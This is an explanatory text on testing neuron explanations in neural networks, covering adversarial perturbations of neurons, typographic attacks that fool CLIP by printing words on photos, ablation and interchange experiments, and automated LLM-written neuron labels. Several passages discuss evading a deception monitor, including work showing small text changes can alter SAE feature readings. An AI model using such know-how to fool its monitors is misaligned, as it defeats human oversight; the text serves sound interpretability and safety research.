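On Paiton's maps, B's lines of equal output bend away from the origin (a plain grey image), which he treats as a sign of selectivity. Lines that bend towards the origin are a sign of invariance. For example, a neuron might respond equally to an edge as its light and dark sides shift position. A search for that neuron's best image would return an edge in one position and wouldn't show that the other positions work just as well.

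In a deep network, the weights multiply the previous layer's activations, not the pixels. The lines are straight in terms of those activations but usually curved in terms of the image, so a researcher has to measure how the neuron responds to changes in the image. Slices help, but they cover only the directions someone chose to examine, and the neuron may behave very differently in others.

### Worst-case inputs

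Some of those other directions lead to very strange results. In 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that an imperceptible change to a picture could make a network change its classification to almost anything. Such pictures are called adversarial examples, and the same method works on single neurons. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, defined a neuron's sensitivity at an image $x$ as the largest change in activation that any small alteration $\delta$ can cause:

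$$s(x,\epsilon)=\max_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon}\,|a(x)-a(x+\delta)|$$

The size $\|\delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1.73. A change of size 1, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each value by about 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To compare neurons, Guo and colleagues divided each neuron's sensitivity by how much its activation normally varies from picture to picture. In an ordinary ResNet-50, small alterations to a picture changed the activations of neurons just before the final classification by more than ten times their normal variation. The researchers then ran the experiment on a monkey, recording from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, where Gross had found face cells. They could not calculate the worst alteration for a living brain, so over six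 days they fitted a network to the recordings, used it to compute alterations, showed the altered pictures to the monkey and refitted the network. The sites were about ten times less sensitive than the neurons in the ordinary ResNet-50. But neurons in networks trained on adversarial examples were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites, and the sites' true sensitivity may be higher than measured because the fitted network was imperfect.

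The researchers also altered pictures from categories to which a site barely responded. At one site, a change of size 2.5 made pictures of dogs excite it as much as the category that normally excited it most. The paper's figure gives the average size needed across 17 sites as 4.0, but its text gives just over 2.5. At size 10, the altered pictures produced 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for the categories that normally excited the sites most, and they usually looked nothing like those categories. Guo and colleagues conclude that even a biological neuron's preference for a category is not a stable property.

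The altered pictures refute the claim that the neuron fires only on X, if that claim covers every possible image. They don't show that the neuron was instead detecting a pattern that usually accompanies X. To establish that, a researcher would have to describe the pattern, find it in ordinary pictures without X and show that the neuron fires on them. The neuron should also not fire when X appears without the pattern. An alteration computed for one neuron and one picture may contain no such pattern, only thousands of tiny changes whose effects on the neuron happen to add up and which would almost never occur together in a photograph. In the monkey, random noise and blends with other pictures had much less effect than the computed alterations.

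Defenders of the label can reply that illusions fool biological detectors too, yet we still accept that people can see dogs. The monkey experiment gives this reply only limited support. It supports the reply for neurons from adversarially trained networks, but neurons from ordinary networks were about ten times more sensitive than the monkey's. It also didn't demonstrate an illusion, because the monkey only had to keep its eyes still and never reported what it saw. When people compared pictures with and without alterations of size 1, they were 51% accurate at spotting the difference, where guessing would give 50%. Guo and colleagues suggest that some later stage in the brain may correct the error, or that primate vision may be less robust than people assume.

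A better defence against adversarial examples is to limit the claim to a stated range of inputs. "In unaltered photographs, this neuron fires on dogs and rarely on anything else" is a useful claim that no adversarial example can refute. But the researcher must state the range in advance, and it must match how people will use the neuron. Someone trying to evade a deception monitor will search for inputs that fool it, so the range for a monitor must include them. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that tiny changes to a text could alter the readings of SAE features with little effect on the language model's activations. They doubt that such features are suitable for monitoring in their current form.

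Worst-case behaviour is therefore a reason to limit the claim that a neuron detects X, and in security work it may be a reason to reject the neuron. For other uses, a researcher can report the smallest alteration that makes the neuron fire without X. This is more informative than saying that adversarial examples exist, because the two kinds of network differed so much.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

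CLIP can make mistakes on inputs that nobody had to compute. Its Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs of someone in the costume, to comics and drawings, and to pictures of the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues wondered whether they could fool CLIP simply by writing on things. They printed a word eight times on each of 1,000 photographs, changing about 7 to 8% of the pixels, and counted how often a classifier built on CLIP switched to the intended class:

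| Text on the photograph | Intended class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The researchers call these typographic attacks. They had searched for words that worked well, so a typical word would probably do worse.

One interpretation is that the Spider-Man neuron represents a broader concept than earlier image neurons did, so whether Spider-Man appears as a photograph or a word is as irrelevant to it as a dog's colour is to a dog detector. CLIP's training makes this plausible, because a picture of the word "spider" probably has a caption about spiders, and responding to the word helps CLIP match the two. The other interpretation is that responding to the word is a failure. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a finance neuron that responds to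 both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. The researchers could get CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making this neuron fire. OpenAI presents this as a case of too much abstraction.

Both sides agree about when the neuron fires. Its response to the written word passes an invariance test if the label is "Spider-Man as a subject, in any medium", but if the label is "Spider-Man is visible", the word is a near miss and the neuron should not have fired. The classifier in the experiment had to identify the object in the photograph, and its mistake was to use the neurons as evidence of what was visible when they supported only the first kind of label.

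The broader concept must also be tested. The neuron should respond to other names for the same subject, as the Spider-Man neuron reportedly does to Peter Parker, the hero's secret identity. It should not respond to unrelated words that merely look similar, but some CLIP neurons do. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Each seems to group unrelated subjects because their names are spelled alike, although Goh and colleagues haven't ruled out coincidence. They compare CLIP's neurons to topics in a collection of texts, and worry that the term "concept neurons" encourages people to read too much into them.

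Later work shows that CLIP's responses to objects and to words are partly separable. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) trained simple classifiers to identify either the object or the printed word from the activations of each layer in transformer versions of CLIP. Information about the object built up gradually, but information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network, after a few attention heads (separate units of the attention layers) that concentrated on the printed area. The researchers then blocked at most 10.1% of the heads from contributing to CLIP's summary of the image. Accuracy on mislabelled pictures rose by up to 22%, while accuracy on ordinary ones fell by less than 1%.

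According to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau showed in 2022 that the two kinds of processing can be separated, but did not locate the parts responsible. The paper also criticises Hufe and colleagues' method of searching through attention weights, which it says becomes noisier in deeper models. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) also assumes that the weakness lies in a small part of the network, so researchers mostly agree that this part exists but still disagree about how to find it.

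Separate routes don't make the combined response a failure. People recognise a face and read a name in different ways, and both can bring the same person to mind. But the experiment shows that CLIP can recognise most objects without responding to words, so an engineer who only cares about visible objects can remove much of the effect of writing. Hufe and colleagues worked with transformers, while the Spider-Man neuron belongs to a convolutional version of CLIP. A more direct test would be to block the route for words in that version and check whether the neuron still fires on the costume. Until then, "Spider-Man and spiders as subjects, shown or written" is the safest label.

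### Recurrence across training runs

Training the same network again from different random weights gives a different set of neurons. If a neuron for some feature appears every time, it is less likely to be an accident of one run. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point. For each neuron $i$ in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four, using activations on 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation they could get with random mixtures of neurons:

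$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{(m)}-\max_r \bar\rho_{i,r}^{(m)}\Big)$$

Here $\rho_{i,j}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ in copy $m$, and $\bar\rho_{i,r}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with random mixture $r$. The researchers called a neuron universal if the result exceeded 0.5, a threshold they admit has no principled basis. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The copies shared their design and training data, which favoured finding universal neurons.

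The few universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some fired after a comma, and others in medical text. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron that responded most to the letter itself and less to tokens beginning with it. Universal neurons also tended to be inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to a single subject.

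In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed the small GPT-2 through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and more than 80% of universal neurons remained universal from one checkpoint to the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold used. At 300,000 steps, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6.

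They also report that setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero changed them very little, even though the others made up about 94% of the neurons. The finding comes from small models and needs independent confirmation before anyone dismisses a neuron as unimportant because it doesn't recur.

Recurrence across networks is good evidence that a neuron's response is not a fluke, but it doesn't confirm the label. Five networks that learn from the same text can all learn to detect the same correlate of X instead of X itself. A universal neuron could also be polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicate neurons within a model and suggest that some may respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones. Such a difference would barely affect a correlation computed over all tokens.

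Requiring a neuron to recur across models would also reject correct explanations. Every CLIP model that Goh and colleagues examined had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom, which seemed to fall under a neuron for Europe instead. The lack of a UK neuron in those models is no reason to doubt the UK neuron in a model that has one. Hu and colleagues describe a similar result for SAEs, where separate training runs can produce different individual features even though each run's features together cover much the same space.

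An explanation of one neuron is a claim about one trained network, and tests on that network can confirm or refute it. A more general claim requires that the neuron recur in other networks. Evidence from several CLIP models supports the claim that such models develop neurons for regions of the world, but they don't all develop one for the UK. A safety team that retrains its model can't assume that its deception neuron is still there, and has to look for it and test it again.

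## Testing whether the network uses what the neuron detects

Suppose again that the team has found a deception neuron, which fires robustly on lies and rarely on anything else. The team might hope to make the model more honest by switching the neuron off. The input-side tests can't show whether this would work, because they compare the neuron's activation with the input and don't measure the activation's effect on the output.

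### How information can go unused

A neuron encodes a property if someone who knows its activation can tell, at least roughly, whether the input has that property. The network uses this information only if later layers respond to it. In a transformer, neuron $j$ contributes its activation times its output weights, $w_j^{\text{out}}$, to the list of numbers for a token. Let $u$ be the input weights of some later neuron. If the activation of neuron $j$ changes by $\Delta$, the later neuron's sum changes directly by

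$$\Delta\,(u\cdot w_j^{\text{out}})$$

This ignores effects that pass through intermediate layers and the rescaling that most transformers apply. If the product is zero for every later unit, neuron $j$ does not affect the model's output, even if it fires on every lie and nothing else. Real products are seldom exactly zero, but they can be too small to change any answer.

Training can produce neurons that detect properties the network doesn't use, because training corrects outputs, and a response that doesn't harm them can survive. Some properties also occur together. Dogs often appear on lawns, so a neuron that helps the network recognise lawns will carry some information about dogs. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task didn't require. In other experiments, researchers' accuracy in reading a property from the activations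 did not reliably indicate how much that property mattered to the model's behaviour. Meta AI (2020) compares the problem to studying a car's exhaust to learn what propels the car. The exhaust varies with the car's speed but doesn't move it.

### Three interventions on one prompt

To find out whether the network uses a neuron, a researcher changes the neuron's activation while keeping the input the same. For example, a researcher could test a neuron labelled "years" on the prompt "The year after 2000 is", which a model completes with "2001". Huang and colleagues require a task that the model solves perfectly, because otherwise a wrong answer after the intervention might be a mistake the model would have made anyway.

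The simplest intervention is ablation. The researcher runs the prompt normally and records the probability of "2001", then runs it again with the neuron held at zero. If the probability falls sharply, the model depends on the neuron for this prompt, but the neuron may not be what represents the year. If the probability doesn't change, the model can answer this prompt without the neuron. It may still need the neuron for other prompts, or other neurons may perform the same function.

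Some researchers instead hold the neuron at its average, reasoning that zero may be an unusual value for it. But Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two methods on networks that classify small photographs and found that averages did significantly more damage than zeros. A possible reason is that ReLU neurons are at exactly zero on many inputs, whereas they may seldom take their average value.

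A researcher can also set the neuron to a high value on a prompt that has nothing to do with years, such as "My favourite food is". If years become more likely as the next word, firing promotes years. The value should be one that the neuron sometimes reaches by itself, because an activation ten times its natural maximum only shows how the model reacts to a value the neuron never reaches. Even a test with a natural value shows only that firing can promote years, and the neuron may rarely have that effect in ordinary use.

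The interchange intervention takes the new value from another run:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is" and record the neuron's activation at the year.
2. Run it on "The year after 2000 is", but replace the activation at the year with the recorded one. Let the model compute everything else as usual.
3. Compare the answer with "2001" and "2024".

Write $M(b)$ for the model's answer to prompt $b$, and $M_{a\leftarrow a(s)}(b)$ for its answer to $b$ when the neuron has the activation it had on prompt $s$. Huang and colleagues' causal claim is then that, for every pair of prompts in the test,

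$$M_{a\leftarrow a(s)}(b)=M(s)$$

Different answers support different conclusions:

| Answer to "The year after 2000 is" | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The neuron's activation alone carried the year to the answer |
| 2021 or 2004 | The neuron carries part of the year, such as the tens digit or the last digit |
| 2001 | The neuron doesn't determine the year here, or shares the job with others |
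| Not a year | The neuron does some other job, or the new value disrupted the model |

Before interpreting "2001", the researcher should check that the two activations differ. If they were 1.9 and 2.0, the swap changed almost nothing. The researcher should also repeat the experiment with many pairs of years and with randomly chosen neurons, to see how often a swap produces the predicted answer by accident. Few single neurons are likely to pass a test this strict, and Huang and colleagues found no convincing evidence that any of the neurons they tested in GPT-2 XL did. A less strict test measures how much the swap raises the probability of "2024".

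### The sentiment neuron

In 2017, Alec Radford and coauthors trained a language model on more than 80 million Amazon reviews. The model was an LSTM, an older design that reads a text in order and keeps updating one list of numbers. A single number in that list strongly predicted whether a review was positive or negative. They called it the sentiment neuron, and it is one of the best-known neurons in a language model.

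Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether sentiment classification depended on it. They ran reviews through the model, took the final list of numbers for each, and trained a simple classifier to predict the sentiment. They then trained the classifier again without the sentiment neuron, and once more with nothing else:

| Numbers given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
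|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the first dataset, each using 100 neurons chosen at random, and most did better than the sentiment neuron alone. They conclude that the model stores a meaningful amount of information about sentiment outside that neuron.

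That conclusion is sound, but the experiment doesn't show how much the original classifier relied on the sentiment neuron. The researchers retrained the classifier after each deletion, so it could learn to get the same information from other neurons. The experiment therefore shows that the sentiment neuron is replaceable. The last row of the table also strongly supports the label, since the neuron's value alone was nearly as good as the thousands of values together.

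The deletion also doesn't show whether the language model itself uses the neuron, because it affected only the separate classifier. To test that, a researcher has to change the neuron's value while the model is writing. Radford and coauthors had done this in their original paper and reported that fixing the neuron at a positive or negative value made the model write positive or negative reviews.

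### Whether selective neurons matter more

Researchers usually pick out a neuron for study because it is selective, and it is tempting to assume that selective neurons are also the important ones. Morcos and colleagues tested this. They measured a neuron's selectivity by comparing its average activation on the class that excites it most, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average on all other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

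$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and one that responds to a single class has a selectivity of 1. The researchers ablated neurons one at a time and recorded how much the network's loss increased. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the increase in loss was only 0.095. In a network for photographs in ten classes it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. The researchers warned that studying highly selective neurons could be misleading.

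Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance is the wrong thing to measure. They trained AlexNet, an early image network, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Removing one neuron that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, a 23-point drop in one lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing that neuron alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, and the largest drop in any class tended to be bigger for selective neurons.

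Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding about overall accuracy, so the two papers mostly disagree about what "important" should mean. One weakness of the reply is that the worst of 365 results will look bad partly by chance. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this by using the training images to rank neurons by their importance to a class and then measuring the damage on other images. They did not retrain the network after removing neurons. In the VGG-16 scene classifier with the "snow" neuron, the four neurons that mattered most for ski resorts had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four of the layer's 512 neurons reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Larger removals gave these results:

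| Neurons removed | Ski resort or not (guessing: 50%) | All 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Across all the classes, removing the 20 neurons most important to a class lowered accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Neurons that were important to many classes also tended to match their labels better.

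This is good evidence that the network recognises each scene with a small group of neurons, but weaker evidence for the neurons' labels. Bau and colleagues chose the neurons by the effect of removing them, and then observed that the labels suited ski resorts. But houses and trees would suit many scenes. In a stricter test, researchers would use each label to predict which classes the network would recognise less accurately, and then remove the neuron to check.

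Ablation also can't show whether a network had to learn selective neurons in the first place, because it removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They added the average selectivity of all neurons, $\mu_{SI}$, to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

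A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. An ordinary ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. With $\alpha=-1$, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. Selectivity could fall to 0.12 before accuracy dropped back to the ordinary network's level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting, and at the strongest setting accuracy was about 25%.

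To check whether the penalty had merely moved the selectivity from single neurons to directions (weighted combinations of neurons), Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective direction. The selectivity of these directions also fell on average across the network, although it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers.

So an image network can classify well with neurons that are much less selective. But the penalised network learned a different solution, so this result doesn't show that an ordinary network ignores its selective neurons. The experiments also concern selectivity for classes. A neuron for wheels responds to cars, buses and bicycles, so it would have a modest score on this index even if "wheels" described it perfectly. Morcos and colleagues did not test selectivity for features of this kind. Leavitt and Morcos mention a study in which ablating neurons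 highly selective for edge orientation did more damage than ablating less selective ones.

More recently, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, found neurons selective for faces, bodies or scenes in 35 trained image models. They then used each model's activations to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs. Leaving out the selective neurons made little difference, and using only those neurons made the predictions much worse. The study didn't test whether the models themselves use the selective neurons, so it doesn't settle the matter against them, though it can seem to.

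Hu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to a neuron's importance for the task. But Dipani and Ratan Murty predicted activity in human brains and did not measure how well the networks did their own tasks. They also fitted the predictions after removing the neurons, so other neurons could take over, as in the sentiment experiment. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle removed selective neurons, tested the models' own recognition, and found a separate deficit for each category.

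### Compensation, roles and averages

A neuron may have a function even if ablating it doesn't change the network's answer. Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the score for "dog", and the network answers "dog" whenever the score is above 2. Removing either neuron leaves a score of 3, so the answer stays the same, but removing both leaves a score of 0 and changes the answer. According to *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), networks withstand damage partly because several neurons can represent the same feature. Leavitt and Morcos report that another group found no benefit from selectivity when they ablated single neurons, but a mild benefit when they ablated many together.

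Later components of a network can also compensate for an ablation. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on language models in which later components partly made up for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varied between inputs. One remedy is to record the later components' activations on a normal run and fix them at those values during the ablation, so that they can't compensate. Any remaining change in the output then comes directly from the ablated part.

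Researchers can ablate neurons in groups when other neurons might compensate for the loss of one. But any network fails if it loses enough neurons, so they also have to remove random groups of the same size for comparison. *GAN Dissection* (2018) includes this control for a network that generates pictures. Removing 20 neurons associated with visible flaws improved the pictures, while removing 20 random ones left their quality unchanged.

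Even when an ablation has an effect, the neuron's role may be unclear. If the model can no longer complete "The year after 2000 is", the missing neuron might have carried the year, the relation "after", or only the information that a number comes next. A better-designed interchange can distinguish some of these possibilities. In one such test, the model reads "The year after 2000 is" while the neuron is set to its activation from "The year before 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should be 2024, the year after 2023. If it carries the relation, the answer should be 1999, and if it carries both, 2022. An answer of 2001 would mean that the neuron determined neither on this pair of prompts. Because each hypothesis predicts a different answer, a correct prediction is much more informative than finding that removing the neuron did some damage.

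An average effect can also hide differences between prompts. Suppose that raising a neuron's activation makes the predicted word more likely by 10 points on 70 prompts and less likely by 10 points on 30. The average is a gain of 4 points, and a researcher who reports only that will describe the neuron wrongly for almost a third of the prompts. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal post, describes two real cases, though neither concerns a single neuron. One was an SAE feature that seemed to help a model work out which of two people in a sentence received something, but was involved only when the names came in one order. The other was a set of directions for steering a model's opinions, which worked smoothly on average but pushed a substantial share of examples the wrong way.

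The post recommends reporting the spread of effects as well as the average. It warns that a researcher who divides the data in enough ways will find some group in which the hypothesis holds. The researcher should therefore base the groups on the explanation, for example by separating prompts with early years from prompts with late years, and choose them before looking at the effects.

### Output-side explanations

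An ablation measures how much a neuron matters, while an output-side explanation describes the effect in words. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) describe two cheap ways to produce one for a language model. The first needs no text at all. A language model ends with a matrix, $W_U$, that turns its final list of numbers into a score for every token it might output next. Multiplying this matrix by the neuron's output weights gives the neuron's direct contribution to each score:

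$$\text{contributions}=W_U\,w_j^{\text{out}}$$

When the neuron fires, it most directly promotes the tokens at the top of this list. The second method raises the neuron's activation while the model processes a sample of texts, and records which tokens this promotes most. It takes more computation but includes effects that pass through later layers. In both cases another language model reads the list of tokens and writes a short description.

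To score a description, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had the model generate text with the neuron's activation raised. A language model acting as judge then received the description and three sets of texts, and had to pick the set produced by raising that neuron. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time. They also tested descriptions on the input side by checking whether texts written to fit a description activated the neuron more than unrelated texts did. Descriptions based on outputs captured the effects of the neuron's firing better than descriptions based on activating inputs, and combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best results on both tests.

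The judge's task is fairly easy because the other two sets come from unrelated neurons, so a description that is much too broad, such as "animals" for a neuron that promotes only dog breeds, could pass. A harder version would include texts from neurons with similar descriptions.

When the input-side and output-side explanations differ, both may be right, as with the neuron that fires after "once upon a" and promotes "time". A full explanation should mention both. In other cases the list of tokens is misleading. A neuron in an early layer may mainly affect later neurons, so its direct contributions to the token scores are small and look random. Another neuron may work by making certain words less likely, which a list of promoted tokens won't show. If the two methods of producing an output-side explanation give different results, the second is more trustworthy, provided the researcher kept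 the activation within its natural range.

For some networks, an explanation can only describe a neuron's effect on the output. In a picture generator, the neurons fire before the picture exists, so a neuron that is active wherever a lampshade will appear can't be detecting lampshades. Bau and colleagues studied a generator trained on photographs of churches. Switching off the 20 neurons that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 generated pictures, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door neurons added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky. "Adds a door" is an incomplete explanation because the effect depends on what the rest of the network is generating there.

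*GAN Dissection* describes a similar limit in pictures of conference rooms. Removing the neurons for tables and chairs made the furniture smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated it. The paper suggests that the network may have learned that a conference room must have chairs. All these results come from groups of 20 neurons, and changing a single neuron might have a much smaller effect.

### Which claims need causal evidence

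A neuron that the network doesn't use can still have a correct explanation. One neuron in Bau and colleagues' scene classifier responds to airplanes, although nobody gave the network object labels. On ImageNet photographs, a simple threshold on the neuron's activation separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. That result would hold even if removing the neuron changed none of the network's answers. Someone who claims only that the neuron detects airplanes has to vary the pictures but doesn't need to intervene on the neuron.

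Leavitt and Morcos would object that such neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding how the network works. This is a fair objection to studying the neuron, but it doesn't make the label false. Researchers can avoid the argument by reporting how well the label fits separately from which outputs the neuron affects and by how much.

A claim about the network's behaviour needs causal evidence. To say that the network classified a picture as an airfield because this neuron fired, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation on that picture and see whether the answer changes. To say that the network uses the firing as a sign of an airplane, they have to swap the neuron's activation between pictures with and without an airplane. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour by editing a neuron has to ablate it on many inputs and check what else gets worse.

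A safety team that only wants an alarm for deception can use precision and recall to measure how well a neuron works as one, without any causal evidence. An ablation would also help the team judge how far to trust the alarm. If the model stops lying when the team holds the neuron at zero, but still does everything else normally, then it would have difficulty lying without setting off the alarm. If it still lies just as well, the alarm depends on a correlation that the next round of training could break.

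## Explanations written and scored by language models

A safety team has to find a deception neuron before it can test one, and a large language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many for people to label by hand. Since 2023, researchers have used language models both to write the labels and to score them. The scores are easy to produce, but later studies have found that a high score is weak evidence that a label is right.

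### Explain, simulate, score

The method comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a project at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe the procedure, which goes roughly as follows for each neuron:

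1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts, record the neuron's activations, and keep the 20 texts that activate it most strongly.
2. Explain: show GPT-4 examples from these texts as a list of tokens, each with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask for a short description of what the neuron fires on.
3. Simulate: give GPT-4 the description and a text without the activations, and ask it to predict the activation at each token.
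4. Score: calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations over all the tokens in the scoring texts.

In the simulation step, GPT-4 gives each whole number $k$ from 0 to 10 a probability $p_k$, and the prediction is the average

$$\hat a=\sum_{k=0}^{10}k\,p_k$$

If GPT-4 puts 70% on 0 and 30% on 10, the predicted activation is 3.

Bills and colleagues regarded a different score as the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much GPT-2 XL's own output changes. Write $m(x)$ for the model's next-token probabilities on text $x$, $m(x;\hat a)$ for the probabilities with the predicted activations in place, and $m(x;\mu)$ for those with the neuron held at its average. If $D$ measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, the score is

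$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(m(x;\hat a),\,m(x))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(m(x;\mu),\,m(x))\big]}$$

Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than always guessing the neuron's average activation score 0. This scoring method took too much computation to run on every neuron, so the researchers mostly used the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute. They also worried that a description might help GPT-4 predict activations in some way people couldn't follow, so they checked whether people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, and people did.

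In its summary of the project, OpenAI says that the "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly, and reports over 1,000 with a score of at least 0.8, out of 307,200 neurons. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, which means the explanations accounted for about 2% of the variation in activation. Scores were lower in deeper layers, and fell steeply when the team explained neurons in larger models. They rose slowly as the explainer became more capable, but GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. When the team searched layer 10 for directions to explain instead of single neurons, the average score rose to 0.718, but the search had adjusted each direction to raise that score.

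OpenAI acknowledged that a neuron might respond to too many things for a short phrase to cover, or to something that people have no word for. It also noted that the explanations describe correlations, so even a high-scoring one could fail badly on unusual text. Nor do they cover the neuron's effect on the model. A neuron that fires on full stops might make a capital letter more likely, or it might help the model count sentences. OpenAI called most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting". According to an August 2023 notice reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the team had also mistakenly run GPT-2 with a slightly different nonlinearity from the original, so the activations in the dataset differ from the true ones.

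### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation needs a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute when researchers want to label millions of SAE features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed tests that need less compute. A typical SAE feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of texts, so they argue that helping someone tell when the feature fires matters more than predicting how strongly it fires.

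In detection, the scorer (another language model) receives the explanation and several short passages, and predicts whether each passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the explanation. If the explanation is "years", the scorer should accept "The treaty dates from «1648»" and reject "The «treaty» dates from 1648".

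Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature fires on the word "on", but only in sports reports, and its label is just "the word 'on'". The label does well at fuzzing, because the correctly marked passages all have "on" marked and the others have random words marked. It does worse at detection, because "on" also appears in many passages where the feature doesn't fire, and the scorer will wrongly count them as matches. The label "sports reports" would do better at detection than at fuzzing, because it picks out roughly the right passages but not the right token, and detection only tests the choice of passages. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest using both. Fuzzing scores agree more closely with simulation scores than any of their other scores do.

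Both tests include passages on which the feature doesn't fire, so in principle they can show that a label is too broad. But random passages rarely include near misses, so tests that use them have the same weakness as top-and-random sampling.

Paulo and colleagues also found features that are hard to describe by their inputs. One feature made the model write words about reputation, but the texts that activated it had nothing simple in common, and its explanation scored only 0.6 on detection. For such features they propose intervention scoring. They change the feature's activation while the model writes, show the text to a second model, and measure how much the change raises the probability that the second model assigns to the explanation. Testers should compare only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough one makes the model produce the same words every time, which makes almost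 any feature easy to describe.

The research group EleutherAI estimated that using its pipeline with Llama 3.1 to label 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

### Explainers trained for the job

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) kept simulation but trained smaller models for the task. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, they labelled all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one model to predict activations from a description and another to write descriptions. The second model wrote 25 candidates for each neuron, and the researchers kept the one with the best simulation score. The candidates' scores can differ widely. For one neuron, an earlier version of the explainer produced a label about technical information, which scored 0.01, and one about stability and reliability, which scored 0.08. The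 best label, a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB", scored 0.86.

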